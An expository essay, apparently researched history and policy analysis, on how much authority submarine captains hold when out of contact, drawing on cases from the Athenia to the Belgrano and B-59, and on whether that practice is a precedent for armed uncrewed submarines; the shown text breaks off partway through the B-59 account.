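# The authority of submarine captains out of contact, and whether it is a precedent for uncrewed submarines

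## What does it mean for a submarine captain to act without contact?

Submarine captains spend much of their time at sea in communications silence, when the submarine cannot send or receive messages or the captain chooses not to transmit because a radio signal could reveal its position. Navies therefore give captains delegated authority, which is permission given in advance to decide on an action without asking again. How much they delegate depends heavily on the weapon. A captain in wartime may have wide freedom to torpedo a warship but none to launch a nuclear missile. Navies have now begun to arm uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs), which are steered by software, remote command or both. Delegated authority matters for these vehicles too, because they lose contact under water for the same physical reasons as crewed submarines.

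### Why radio fails under water

Salt makes seawater conduct electricity. A radio wave that enters it drives electric currents that turn the wave's energy into heat, so the signal fades with depth. The skin depth is the distance below the surface at which the signal has dropped to 37% of its strength at the surface. Space Academy, an Australian website, gives the approximation δ ≈ 500/√(σf), where δ is the skin depth in metres, f is the frequency in hertz and σ is the conductivity of the water, about 4 siemens per metre for the sea. At 300 megahertz, a frequency typical of military satellite links, the skin depth is about 1.5 centimetres. At 20 kilohertz it is about 1.8 metres, and at 75 hertz about 29 metres.

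Navies therefore broadcast to submerged crews at very low frequency (VLF), between 3 and 30 kilohertz. Even at these frequencies, Space Academy puts the deepest likely reception at about 20 metres, where by the same formula roughly a hundred-thousandth of the signal strength remains. Only the antenna has to be that shallow, so the submarine can stay deeper while trailing a long wire or floating a buoy, as the electronics magazine Silicon Chip describes.

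VLF is also slow. A wave at 20 kilohertz is 15 kilometres long, so any antenna people can build is tiny by comparison. Gast (2019) explains that such an antenna needs very high power and high efficiency, and that high efficiency reduces bandwidth, limiting a typical transmitter to about 200 bits per second. The US Navy divided its broadcast into as many as four channels of 50 bits per second each, according to *Submarine Communications Shore Infrastructure*, a 1995 Navy plan that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online. One sequence of messages normally lasted two hours. In that time a single channel can carry at most 45,000 characters, about the length of a long magazine article, before any allowance for encryption. A three-megabyte photograph would take more than five days to send over one channel.

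Lower-frequency radio signals reach deeper submarines but carry much less data. Extremely low frequency (ELF) signals, at 40 to 80 hertz, reached submarines several hundred feet down. The Association of Old Crows' *The Bat, the Whale, and the Secretive ELF* puts their data rate at one bit per second or less. The Navy used ELF as a "bellringer", a short alert telling the crew to come shallower and receive messages on a faster channel. It closed its two ELF transmitters, in Wisconsin and Michigan, in 2004.

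The faster channel is usually a satellite. In 1995 the US submarine satellite link ran at 4,800 baud, nearly a hundred times the rate of a VLF channel. Its signals penetrate at most a few centimetres of water, so the captain must come to periscope depth and raise an antenna above the surface, where a radar operator or a lookout may spot it. Navy planners wanted to avoid this exposure, so their requirements, archived by FAS, included continuous written traffic without an exposed mast.

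Sending is harder than receiving for a submerged crew. Silicon Chip notes that they cannot transmit at the frequencies that penetrate seawater, because the antenna would be impossibly long and need too much power. They must instead use higher frequencies from at or near the surface, and an enemy with suitable receivers can detect the transmission and locate its source. Johnston and Richardson, in *Unmanned, Unseen & Under the Sea*, written around 2011 when Richardson commanded the US submarine force, warned that determined adversaries would keep getting better at this. They added that many undersea forces in history had died because they wrongly thought their communications were secure.

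A submarine's isolation is temporary. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association of submariners and their supporters, submarine communications are robust compared with those of other forces, although crews cannot transmit at every depth and speed and cannot receive much data when the submarine is deep and moving fast or under ice. Headquarters can usually get a short message to the captain eventually, but the captain can seldom ask a question and get a prompt answer.

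### Sailing orders, and the broadcast that nobody answers

Captains must therefore get most of what they need from headquarters before departure. US submarines deploy under letters of instruction, which set the mission. These letters are backed by the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, so that subordinates can carry on when no further orders reach them. Johnston and Richardson wanted such statements written so that captains could use their initiative and take opportunities headquarters had not foreseen.

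Headquarters also assigns the submarine an area of water, keeping friendly boats apart so that they don't collide or torpedo each other by mistake. The system works only among navies that take part. In 2009 a British and a French submarine collided. Hydro International's *The Prevention of Mutual Interference Within the Subsea Littoral* lists likely causes that include France's absence from NATO's scheme for allocating waterspace, the quietness of both boats, and bad luck.

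Captains also have rules of engagement, the orders stating when, where and against whom they may use force. These rules account for most of the difference between a peacetime patrol and a wartime one. In the U.S. Navy's *Commander's Intent for the United States Submarine Force and Supporting Organizations* (2018), the force's commanders told captains that the two kinds of operation were identical "except for permission to fire".

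At sea, the crew listens to the submarine broadcast, which headquarters sends whether or not it knows that anyone is receiving it. The 1995 plan describes a continuous sequence of messages in order of priority. Satellite messages also arrive at scheduled times, according to a US Navy training manual on the website TPub. The crew copies what it needs and does not reply. Johnston and Richardson made it a principle that submarines would not acknowledge messages unless there was a military need. This protects the submarine, but headquarters cannot be sure which messages it has received. Staff ashore may believe they have changed the rules of engagement while a captain who has not heard the message is still following the old ones.

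Navies publish little about the exact drill for a missed broadcast, but the main choices follow from the rest of the system. The last orders received stay in force, since nothing has replaced them. The crew can wait for the next transmission, or the captain can come shallower and raise a mast. According to SAE Mobilus' *Undersea Communications Between Submarines and Unmanned Undersea Vehicles* (2016), the only method then available when an enemy was jamming the area was to sail to unaffected water and communicate from there. Each of these options takes time or risks exposure, so a captain in the middle of something important may decide to go without news for a while. Missing a broadcast gives the captain no new permissions, so an attack that was forbidden before the gap remains forbidden during it, unless the sailing orders provided for exactly that case.

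Paulo Frade commanded the Portuguese submarine *Arpão* from 2016 to 2018 and now works for a manufacturer of submarine weapons. Frade (2026) writes in *Leading in the Dark* that shore transmits and the submarine receives, and that a reply may be hours away if it comes at all. Captains therefore sail with orders they must interpret as well as execute.

### Four meanings of "authority"

A captain out of contact can "have authority" in four different senses, and an argument for giving a machine authority in one sense may not support giving it authority in another.

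Acting without contact most commonly means that the captain has authority over method, deciding how to carry out a mission that someone else has set. The captain chooses the route, depth and speed, when to listen for messages, and how to use the sensors. Frade recalls an unidentified contact that the crew could probably have identified within minutes by switching on a sensor, at the risk of revealing the boat. No headquarters could have judged that trade-off better than the people in the control room, and nobody would expect a captain to ask.

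Authority over targets is more serious. Superiors have settled what kinds of target the captain may attack, and the captain judges whether a sonar contact is one of them. Sonar that only listens seldom identifies a contact precisely. Frade describes one that behaved for long stretches like a merchant ship until small changes in speed and course suggested something else. In another case the crew tracked a contact for nearly nine hours and classified it three times before Frade gave the order "weapons free". Portugal was not at war in those years, so that was presumably an exercise, but a captain in combat would have to make the same judgement, and could sink a ship full of civilians by getting it wrong.

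A captain may also have authority to depart from orders when the facts have changed. For example, the enemy may have left, or the war may have ended, since the orders were issued. The 2018 guidance expressly covers this, telling captains that full use of their authority might include "making decisions outside the book" or saying no. A captain can use this authority to attack when the plan was to wait, or to hold fire when the plan was to attack.

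The last meaning is the physical ability to fire, which is not a form of permission. A crew with a conventional torpedo in the tube can launch it without anything from shore, even against orders. Engineers can remove that ability. A permissive action link, for example, is a lock on a nuclear weapon that opens only with a code, so a crew without the code cannot use the weapon even if the captain believes it should. The clearest example of the difference between what a crew may do and what it can do is B-59, a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

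Senior officers tend not to separate these meanings when they praise their captains. The 2018 guidance says captains have more freedom of action than anyone else in the US military. In February 2026 the head of the US Navy told an audience of submariners that in a conflict their boats would not be waiting for permission, according to the prepared text in Navy Dispatch's *CNO remarks to Navy Submarine League Pacific Southwest* (2026). The speech was about submarines already at war and on an assigned mission, so it is good evidence that captains have wide authority over method, but not that they may start a war. Their freedom over method also has limits. The U.S. Navy's *Commander's Intent 3.0* (2020), which replaced the 2018 guidance, expects submarines to coordinate closely with other forces in a major war, and contrasts this with the Second World War, when they often operated on their own.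 In all three texts commanders are addressing their own people, so the texts show what the Navy wants from its captains, which may differ from what captains do under pressure.

### Nuclear weapons and silence

Navies can tolerate some bad decisions by captains when the weapons are conventional. Nuclear weapons make a bad decision much more serious, and governments have developed separate ideas about their use.

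Positive control means that a weapon may be used only after a specific order arrives. Under it, the crew of a ballistic missile submarine (SSBN), a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles, does not launch merely because radio messages stop. Because the order has to get through, the 1995 plan let the US military's top commanders take over the submarine broadcast at any moment to send an emergency action message, a short coded order for US nuclear forces to act.

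Predelegation is authority, given in advance, to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. For example, a president might tell an admiral that the admiral may use nuclear weapons if an enemy attack has destroyed the capital and nobody in the government can be reached. Without predelegation, silence would simply mean that the admiral may not use the weapons, but now it is part of the evidence that the stated circumstances have come about. The admiral could mistake a broken antenna for the destruction of the capital, since both can cause silence.

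Both stem from the always/never dilemma, the conflict between making a weapon always work when ordered and making sure it never works otherwise. A lock whose code is held ashore will stop a rogue crew from firing, but it will also stop a loyal crew if the code doesn't reach them. Better radios and locks can ease the conflict, but it is more severe for submarines than for missile silos or airfields because radio links are less reliable under water.

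The same conflict arises, with smaller stakes, for an armed UUV. In one list of principles, Johnston and Richardson asked that crewed submarines keep the greatest possible autonomy but assumed that, for the foreseeable future, uncrewed systems would fire only when directed by a human with some means of checking the target. On that view, an armed vehicle would need a better link to its operators than an unarmed one, even though links are worst underwater. The problem has become more pressing since the British and US navies fired a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine for the first time, which *Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time By U.S., U.K* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September. A navy that wants such a vehicle to fight beyond the reach of its operators would have to let software make at least some of the decisions that captains now make alone. Does the long practice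 of trusting captains out of contact justify trusting software in the same way?

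## How have captains used this authority in conventional war?

Captains had very different amounts of authority in the two largest submarine campaigns of the Second World War. The US Navy gave its captains broad permission on the first day of its war with Japan and left most later decisions to them. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's U-boats, used radio to position his boats around the Atlantic and gather them to attack convoys.

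### Broad permission and close control

Before the Second World War, treaties required a submarine captain to stop a merchant ship, search it and see its passengers and crew to safety before sinking it, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, set these rules aside with the order "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." The U.S. Naval Institute, an association of naval professionals, notes that President Woodrow Wilson had called the same policy immoral, and a reason for war, when German U-boats practised it 24 years earlier.

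Stark's order widened the captains' authority over targets. They still had to judge whether a ship was Japanese, but they no longer had to warn it or provide for its crew. They also had wide authority over method, since the campaign consisted of attacks on one convoy, or even one ship, at a time. Some captains made little use of this authority. Holwitt (2009), in *Execute Against Japan*, describes how the Navy relieved captains for lack of aggressiveness and replaced them with younger, bolder ones. Dudley "Mush" Morton, whom Holwitt credits with doing most to make the submarine force aggressive, had been about to leave it in 1942 after losing an earlier command. The conduct of American captains later in the war therefore partly reflects which captains the Navy chose to keep.

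Dönitz's captains had less say in where they fought. The entry for 1 June 1941 in U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, the daily record of his headquarters, lists four boats in a patrol line between two map squares, five more on their way to join it and two refuelling. When one boat found a convoy, its captain reported it by radio and headquarters sent others to join the attack. Once there, the captains mostly decided how to attack.

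This system needed a great deal of radio traffic, which helped the Allies find and avoid U-boats. Direction finders ashore and aboard escort ships could locate a U-boat from its transmissions without decoding them. British codebreakers read much of the traffic from the middle of 1941, lost access for most of 1942 after the Germans improved their Enigma cipher machine, and then broke the cipher again. The Admiralty used the decoded messages to steer convoys around the patrol lines, and the US Navy later used them to hunt the submarines that refuelled the others. The number of U-boats Dönitz lost this way is hard to estimate because Allied radar, aircraft and escorts were improving in the same years.

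The two navies' practices partly overlapped. American headquarters also sent captains intelligence and instructions by radio, and by 1945 some American submarines hunted in groups.

Some of the codebooks that helped the British came from U-110, which the Royal Navy captured in May 1941. Its captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, died that day. On the first day of the war between Britain and Germany, Lemp had sunk a passenger liner while commanding another boat, U-30.

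### Two liners in 1939

Lemp sighted the liner *Athenia* north-west of Ireland at about 4.30 p.m. on 3 September 1939. It was bound for Montreal with 1,418 people aboard. Germany's rules copied most of the treaty restrictions, so Lemp had to stop and search a merchant ship before attacking it. He followed the liner for about three hours and then fired two torpedoes. One exploded in the engine room, and 117 people died. One of Lemp's crew, Adolf Schmidt, later swore that there had been no warning shot, according to Papers Past's *Athenia Sinking*, a 1946 newspaper report.

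Dönitz told the Nuremberg court that Lemp had broken specific orders to spare all passenger liners, even those that were armed or in convoy. The Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, which includes this testimony, is condensed from a report by three US naval officers who attended. The order Dönitz meant may have been issued after the attack, since the German navy tightened its controls because of the sinking. Either way, Lemp had no authority to sink an ordinary liner without warning.

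Lemp said he had taken the *Athenia* for an armed merchant cruiser, a liner converted into a warship, which he could lawfully have attacked on sight. He said the ship was darkened, zigzagging and away from the normal shipping routes, but eyewitnesses later denied this. A German naval staff memorandum dated 22 September, a few days before U-30 came home, proposed sinking darkened ships without warning and writing in the log that the captain had thought the target was an enemy cruiser. Dönitz maintained that nobody had approved the proposal. Lemp may still have made an honest mistake, but a captain covering up a deliberate attack would probably have given the same explanation.

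Lemp learned what he had sunk within minutes, from radio reports. A standing order required captains to report such incidents by radio immediately, according to Nuremberg testimony in Harvard Law School's collection, but Lemp told headquarters nothing until he reached port 23 days later. Meanwhile, Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, denied that any U-boat had been nearby, and seems to have believed it. After learning the truth, he decided against a court-martial and had the submarine's log altered to hide the attack.

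Germany later loosened its rules, but headquarters made the changes. According to the Navy Department Library's account, it allowed captains to attack escorted passenger ships from 29 October and armed liners from 17 November.

British captains were still under the old restrictions that December, when Edward Bickford, commanding HMS *Salmon*, heard the engines of a large ship in the North Sea. He came to periscope depth and saw the German liner *Bremen* passing within torpedo range. In the British account, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, he ordered his crew to uncover the gun and fire across the liner's bows. Then a German aircraft appeared and he had to dive. According to the Manawatu Times' *Submarine Commander Tells How He Spared the Bremen* (1939), he could easily have fired six torpedoes as he went down. He let the liner go because he could not meet the requirements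 of international law, which would have made him responsible for the safety of its very large crew.

Dominion's *Bremen in Range of Torpedo* (1939) reports that the German High Command gave a different account, crediting an aircraft protecting the liner with forcing the submarine under and so preventing an attack. The official German news agency, however, denied that the aircraft was escorting the *Bremen*. Both sides had propaganda reasons for their versions, and Britain had a particular interest in contrasting the incident with the sinking of the *Athenia*. But both agree that an aircraft forced *Salmon* to dive, so Bickford may have lost the chance to attack as well as choosing not to take it.

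Before the aircraft came, the captain surfaced to order the *Bremen* to stop, according to RN Subs, a British submariners' website. This is the best evidence of his restraint, because surfacing exposed his boat, and a captain who meant to sink the liner regardless could have fired from periscope depth and stayed hidden. He tried to follow the rules with the liner, but he was willing to attack warships when his orders allowed it. He had sunk a U-boat eight days earlier, and he torpedoed two German cruisers the day after he met the *Bremen*.

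### Nine broadcasts about the *Awa Maru*

Late in the war the United States proposed, through Switzerland, that Japan carry relief supplies to Allied prisoners, and guaranteed the ships safe passage. Japan put most of the supplies aboard a freighter, the *Awa Maru*, and filled the remaining space with war materials. American captains had been free to sink Japanese freighters on sight for more than three years, so the ship's safety depended on every captain along its route knowing it was exempt.

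*The Sinking and the Salvage of the Awa Maru*, a declassified article from the US National Security Agency, describes how the warning failed to reach Commander Charles Loughlin of USS *Queenfish*. Headquarters broadcast the ship's route, schedule and description three times a night for three nights, but bad atmospheric conditions kept the *Queenfish* from receiving a readable copy. The communications officer was not worried, because the message was in plain language and important messages always came in cipher. He picked up a copy when the submarine reached Saipan in early March, where headquarters was repeating the broadcast. Somebody then filed it without showing it to Loughlin.

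He did see a third message, on 28 March, when he was back on patrol in the Taiwan Strait. It instructed captains to let the *Awa Maru* pass between 30 March and 4 April and described the ship as "lighted at night and plastered with white crosses". But it went to every American submarine in the Pacific, did not give the route, and made sense only to someone who had read the earlier messages.

On the night of 1 April another submarine reported attacking a convoy nearby, and Loughlin hurried through fog to join the attack. His radar picked up a ship at 17,000 yards, about the range at which it normally detected a destroyer. The ship was making 16 knots, did not zigzag and was heading for the scene of the other attack. Visibility was about 200 yards, so Loughlin could not see the lights and white crosses. Convinced that he had found a warship, he closed to 1,200 yards and fired four torpedoes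 set to run three feet deep, the depth for a destroyer. All four hit. Only one of the 2,004 people aboard survived, and the survivor told Loughlin's crew which ship they had sunk.

Loughlin reported this promptly. Admiral Ernest King, the commander of the US fleet, had him removed from command and court-martialled. The court accepted that the attack was justified by the information he had, found him guilty only of negligence and gave him a letter of admonition. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded US naval forces in the Pacific, feared that Japan would take revenge on prisoners of war. He was so angry at the light sentence that he sent the members of the court a letter of reprimand, a more serious punishment than Loughlin's.

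People have argued about the blame ever since. The Naval Submarine League's book review *The Sinking of the AWA MARU and Japanese-American Relation, 1945-1995* mentions the Japanese captain's poor seamanship and the contraband in the holds. Loughlin could not see the cargo and did not know which ship he was attacking, so the contraband cannot have justified his decision. The negligence was mainly in how the *Queenfish* handled its messages, and a captain is responsible for that even when someone else files them.

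If a captain misses a broadcast, it is safe to continue under the last orders received when those orders are to hold fire. Loughlin's orders were to attack, so the missing message left him with too much authority, and headquarters had no way of knowing this.

### Orders to stop, May 1945

Dönitz had the same problem on a larger scale when Germany collapsed. Hoheisel and Huxmann (2000) quote Stephen Roskill, the official British historian of the naval war, who wrote that Dönitz broadcast an order to all U-boats at 3.14 p.m. on 4 May 1945 to cease hostilities and return to base. Forty-five were in the Atlantic. According to Roskill, many did not receive the message, and some that did ignored it.

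A captain who had not received the ceasefire order was still under orders to attack Allied shipping. On 5 May 1945, U-853 sank the American collier *Black Point* off Rhode Island. On the night of 7 May, U-2336 sank two merchant ships, *Avondale Park* and *Sneland I*, off the Scottish coast. The captain of U-2336 later said he had not received the order. US warships sank U-853 the day after its attack, killing everyone aboard, and the attack alone does not show whether its captain had missed the order or ignored it.

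Other captains obeyed. In an English account that Hoheisel and Huxmann reprint, the captain of U-2511 got inside a screen of escorts with six torpedo tubes ready, carried out a dummy attack on a target too close to miss, and went deep without firing. If the story is accurate, he chose not to fire because he had received an order that others had missed.

Even a quick correction could come too late. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Victory in Europe*, on 5 May Dönitz's staff apparently sent the codeword for crews to scuttle their boats, and he apparently cancelled the order within eight minutes. Crews still scuttled 87 submarines that day. Many of them may have preferred sinking their boats to handing them over, so we cannot tell from the total how many missed the cancellation.

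### HMS *Conqueror* and the *General Belgrano*, 1982

In the Falklands War, by contrast, British captains could generally attack Argentine warships only inside a total exclusion zone. Britain had declared this zone, which reached 200 nautical miles from the Falkland Islands, after Argentina invaded the islands in April 1982. On 30 April ministers made an exception that let captains attack Argentina's aircraft carrier outside the zone.

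Commander Christopher Wreford-Brown of HMS *Conqueror*, a nuclear-powered submarine with conventional torpedoes, had orders to find the cruiser *General Belgrano* and stay with it. According to a history written with his help and later published by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, he also had a standing order to attack once the rules of engagement allowed it. On 1 May he found the cruiser refuelling from a tanker. One of his officers, Sethia, wrote in *Narenda Sethia's Diary* that the ships "would have made a superb target" but were unfortunately south of the exclusion zone. Wreford-Brown followed the cruiser for more than a day without firing.

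A minister confirmed to Parliament in 1984 that the captain of *Conqueror* had not asked for permission to attack the Argentine cruiser *Belgrano* (Hansard 1984). The request came from Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the British task force. Woodward believed that the *Belgrano* and the Argentine carrier were closing on his ships from two sides. He also feared that *Conqueror* would lose the cruiser over the Burdwood Bank, where the water was too shallow for a submarine to follow without a high risk of detection.

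Early on 2 May, Woodward ordered *Conqueror* to attack the *Belgrano* group, although naval headquarters at Northwood, near London, commanded the submarines. GCHQ describes the order as significantly exceeding his authority. He expected the Northwood staff to stop it, and they did, by leaving it off the submarine broadcast. The signal still got the question to ministers quickly, as he had intended. They were meeting at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, and agreed to let British forces attack Argentine warships outside the zone. Hansard (1985) adds that the new permission had geographical limits.

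The change took hours to reach the submarine. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, in *Letter to Denzil Davies MP (General Belgrano)*, put the ministers' decision at about 1 p.m. In an extract from her memoirs, Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Decision to sink the Belgrano*, the order leaves Northwood half an hour later. Hansard's *General Belgrano* covers its reception, and the submarine's log, which GCHQ reproduces, covers the attack. With the log's times converted from what appears to be Greenwich Mean Time, the afternoon went like this:

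| London time, 2 May 1982 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 p.m. | Ministers agree to change the rules |
| 1.30 p.m. | Northwood sends the order |
| After 3 p.m. | The crew begins to receive it, garbled |
| After 5 p.m. | *Conqueror* reports that it has understood the order |
| 7.57 p.m. | Wreford-Brown fires three torpedoes |

HMS Conqueror's crew had damaged the wireless mast in rough weather in late April and had failed to repair it during two nights on the surface. Wreford-Brown told GCHQ that a message that should have taken a few minutes to receive took about two hours. He stayed at periscope depth for most of that time while the cruiser General Belgrano slowly drew ahead, to about 12,000 yards. After getting a clean copy, he needed almost three hours to get into position, partly because an escorting destroyer was too close to his first choice of firing point. He fired from 1,400 yards.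 GCHQ gives the number of Argentine dead as 323, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *General Belgrano torpedoed by HMS Conqueror* gives 321.

Two official descriptions of his authority seem to conflict. According to the 1985 parliamentary answer, the new rules permitted an attack, but according to the official despatch in The Gazette, a government journal, *Conqueror* received an order to make one. The difference arises because the standing order already required Wreford-Brown to attack once the rules allowed it, so the permission worked as an order. He chose how to attack the target London had selected.

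By the time Wreford-Brown understood the message, the *Belgrano* was heading west, away from the British ships, and he could not tell why. According to GCHQ, the Argentine commander had postponed the attack because the wind was too light to launch heavily loaded aircraft, and British intelligence did not learn this until after the sinking. Wreford-Brown could therefore have questioned the order because the facts had changed. The Guardian reported him as saying that London confirmed the order during the afternoon, and suggested that it did so after he had reported the change of course. Thatcher maintained that the cruiser's exact position and course were irrelevant because it remained a threat. An Argentine admiral, Enrique Molina Pico, later agreed that the turn away was only temporary. The course is the only fact relevant to either argument that Wreford-Brown might have known when London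 did not.

A Foreign Office minute from Weston, in *Rules of Engagement for SSNs*, recorded a suspicion that commanders had exaggerated when they said they needed 12 hours to reach a submarine. A colleague, David Gillmore, wrote on it that the speed of transmission seemed "to vary in proportion to the aggressiveness of the instruction". The 12-hour figure may have a more innocent explanation, since Wreford-Brown said that his crew read the broadcast every 12 hours while travelling south fast and deep, and every two hours once in the patrol area. Still, the suspicion shows how hard it was for civilians in London to check a claim that a submarine was out of reach.

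Two days later, *Conqueror* was returning to look for the cruiser's escorts, which the crew now had permission to sink. Headquarters ordered Wreford-Brown not to attack warships rescuing survivors, according to Hansard (1984). On the morning of 4 May the crew found a hospital ship with a destroyer helping in the search, and left them alone. The garbled message of 2 May had only delayed an attack, but if this order had been similarly delayed, he might have sunk a ship that was rescuing survivors.

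### What caused the failures

Loughlin sank the *Awa Maru* because he misidentified it, and Lemp sank the *Athenia* for the same reason if he was telling the truth. Loughlin had a radar echo in fog and a plausible theory about what it was. Lemp had about three hours to identify his target, starting in daylight, so his mistake is harder to excuse. Better sensors might have helped either captain, but only if he was willing to give up a theory that fitted most of what he could see.

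Some of the attacks after the German ceasefire, and much of what happened aboard the *Queenfish*, occurred because messages never arrived. Missing a message could also endanger the crew it was meant for. In January 1945 the crew of the US salvage ship *Extractor* received a garbled message they could not decode. They did not ask for a repeat because they were under radio silence, a rule meant to protect them. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Last Sacrifices* explains that the message was an order to turn back. A US submarine then sank the ship by mistake.

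Cases in which a captain simply misread an order are harder to find. Loughlin understood what the message of 28 March said, but could not tell that it applied to the waters he was in. His communications officer had earlier misjudged a message's importance because it was not encrypted. In both cases the sender assumed knowledge that the reader lacked, and a clearer radio signal would not have supplied it.

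Some commanders exceeded their orders, including the U-boat captains who received the ceasefire and ignored it, and perhaps Lemp. Woodward did so too, but he was an admiral in contact with headquarters, and the Northwood staff controlled the broadcast and stopped his order there. Nobody could stop a U-boat captain from firing his torpedoes in the same way, so even if better communications had brought him the ceasefire order, he could still have disobeyed it.

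These cases can't show how often captains made mistakes. Historians remember the attacks on the *Athenia* and the *Awa Maru* because they went wrong, and the *Bremen* is well known partly because Britain wanted the story told. A captain who left a doubtful contact alone usually got no publicity. Calculating an error rate would require counting all such decisions, including the correct ones, across thousands of patrols. The reasons of crews that died are lost, and some logs are false. Besides the forged page in U-30's log, the Navy Department Library's account describes orders in early 1940 for captains to fake their logs so that neutral governments would blame mines for the ships they had lost.

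Even with complete, honest logs, anyone calculating an error rate would still have to decide what to count as an error. A captain who torpedoed an enemy freighter without warning in September 1939 was breaking the rules, while an American captain who did the same to a Japanese freighter in 1942 was doing his job. The rate would depend on what governments had forbidden as well as on how well captains judged.

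## What happened aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo into waters where the US Navy was hunting submarines. On 27 October, American destroyers found B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. According to one of his officers, he thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Nobody fired it, and another officer aboard, Vasili Arkhipov, later became famous as the man who saved the world. But the witnesses disagree about when Savitsky gave the order, whether it reached anyone who could carry it out, and what Arkhipov did about it.

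### Written orders and remembered ones

In May 1962 the Soviet leadership decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba and planned to base submarines there as well. Four diesel-powered submarines of the class NATO called Foxtrot (B-4, B-36, B-59 and B-130) left the Kola Bay, in north-west Russia, on the night of 1 October for the port of Mariel, west of Havana. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them with a nuclear warhead. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) gives the warhead's yield as about 15 kilotons, similar to the Hiroshima bomb. The American commanders who hunted the submarines did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

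The nuclear torpedoes came aboard shortly before departure, each with an officer to look after it. *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Stricker, 2023) reports that this officer slept beside the weapon and was the only person with the keys for loading it. None of the accounts mentions a permissive action link or any other lock that needed a code from Moscow, so a captain with the officer's cooperation could probably have fired without permission.

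It is less clear whether he was allowed to. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, compared US Navy records with two books based on interviews with veterans, one by Alexander Mozgovoi, a Russian military journalist, and the other by Peter Huchthausen, a retired US Navy captain who had served on one of the destroyers. Mozgovoi wrote that the Main Naval Staff in Moscow could authorise the use of conventional torpedoes, but that only a special order from the minister of defence could release the nuclear ones, an example of positive control.

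*Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a talk Arkhipov gave in Moscow in 1997, quotes point 8 of the captains' battle instructions. It allowed them to use conventional weapons on the order of the navy's commander-in-chief, or "in case of an armed attack at the submarine". On paper, then, a captain could fire an ordinary torpedo in self-defence without asking anyone, but he needed Moscow's permission to fire the nuclear one.

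Ryurik Ketov, the captain of B-4, remembered much looser instructions. In a recollection that Stricker quotes, Vice-Admiral A. I. Rassokha told the captains to write down three cases in which they should use the nuclear torpedo: if their hull was holed under water, if gunfire holed it on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. Rassokha then suggested that they use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards. This would have been predelegation, because a captain with a hole in his hull would not have needed a message from Moscow. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, also describes oral instructions of this kind.

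In Huchthausen's book, the head of the Soviet navy gives similar instructions, but Huchthausen imagined the dialogue, and Drent found this account less credible than Mozgovoi's. Later in the book, one of the captains opens his sealed orders and reads rules that match Mozgovoi's. Both versions could be right if Rassokha told the captains more than anyone was willing to write down.

The Soviet navy did give at least one captain broad orders that autumn. According to Burr and Blanton, the captain of B-75, another submarine with nuclear torpedoes, had orders to use any weapons to defend Soviet transport ships that came under attack. This makes Ketov's recollection more plausible. But at least one officer believed that the written rule applied. When Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of B-130, told his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, the officer guarding it warned him that they could not arm it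 without permission from headquarters.

Neither version covered what happened to Savitsky on 27 October. No account describes a hole in B-59's hull, and Moscow sent no order to fire.

### A warning that may not have arrived

On 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" to stop ships from carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. There was no internationally understood way to contact an unidentified submerged submarine, so the US Navy invented one. In *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24* (1962), the State Department asked the embassy to pass the details to the Soviet government. American forces would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", perhaps with a code signal, to tell a submarine that it could surface and identify itself. In its own message, the Navy added that the submarine should surface on an easterly course. The explosives were practice depth charges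 about the size of hand grenades. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, described them to Kennedy and his advisers. The president's brother Robert noted that those few minutes worried the president more than any others.

In later interviews the Soviet captains said that they had never received this notice. But Huchthausen reported that Moscow relayed it on the submarine broadcast on 25 October, and Drent accepts that Savitsky had it. Savitsky may still not have received it, because a submarine can miss a message that headquarters broadcasts, as the *Awa Maru* case showed. The captains had particular trouble with this broadcast because it went out at midnight in Moscow, which was four in the afternoon in the western Atlantic, so they had to raise an antenna in daylight while American aircraft were searching for them. At least one captain asked for a different time and did not get it.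 The captains may instead have received the notice and forgotten it, or preferred not to remember it, since a captain who knew about the signals would have had less excuse for mistaking them for an attack.

The captains knew little about the crisis. On 23 October headquarters ordered them to take up patrol areas, stay on full alert and expect American provocations. Arkhipov said that they followed events through scraps of American public radio and understood that the situation was tense, but learned only after coming home how close it had been to war. Sending messages was also difficult. After B-36 surfaced, its crew needed 48 attempts to get a radio report through to Russia. Sherwin, a historian who had served in a US anti-submarine squadron during the crisis, mentions a further order in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*. It told the captains to open a continuous channel to Moscow, which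 they could have taken as a sign that fighting was about to start.

### 27 October, hour by hour

An American patrol aircraft sighted B-59 on the surface at dusk on 25 October, about 350 miles south-west of Bermuda. Drent used US records to reconstruct what followed. Early on 27 October, in darkness and squalls, an aircraft from the carrier *Randolph* dropped listening buoys and detected the submarine. The crew apparently did not know they had been detected and stayed on the surface until another aircraft found them at about nine in the morning. They dived, but according to Mozgovoi they had been recharging the batteries and had reached only a low charge.

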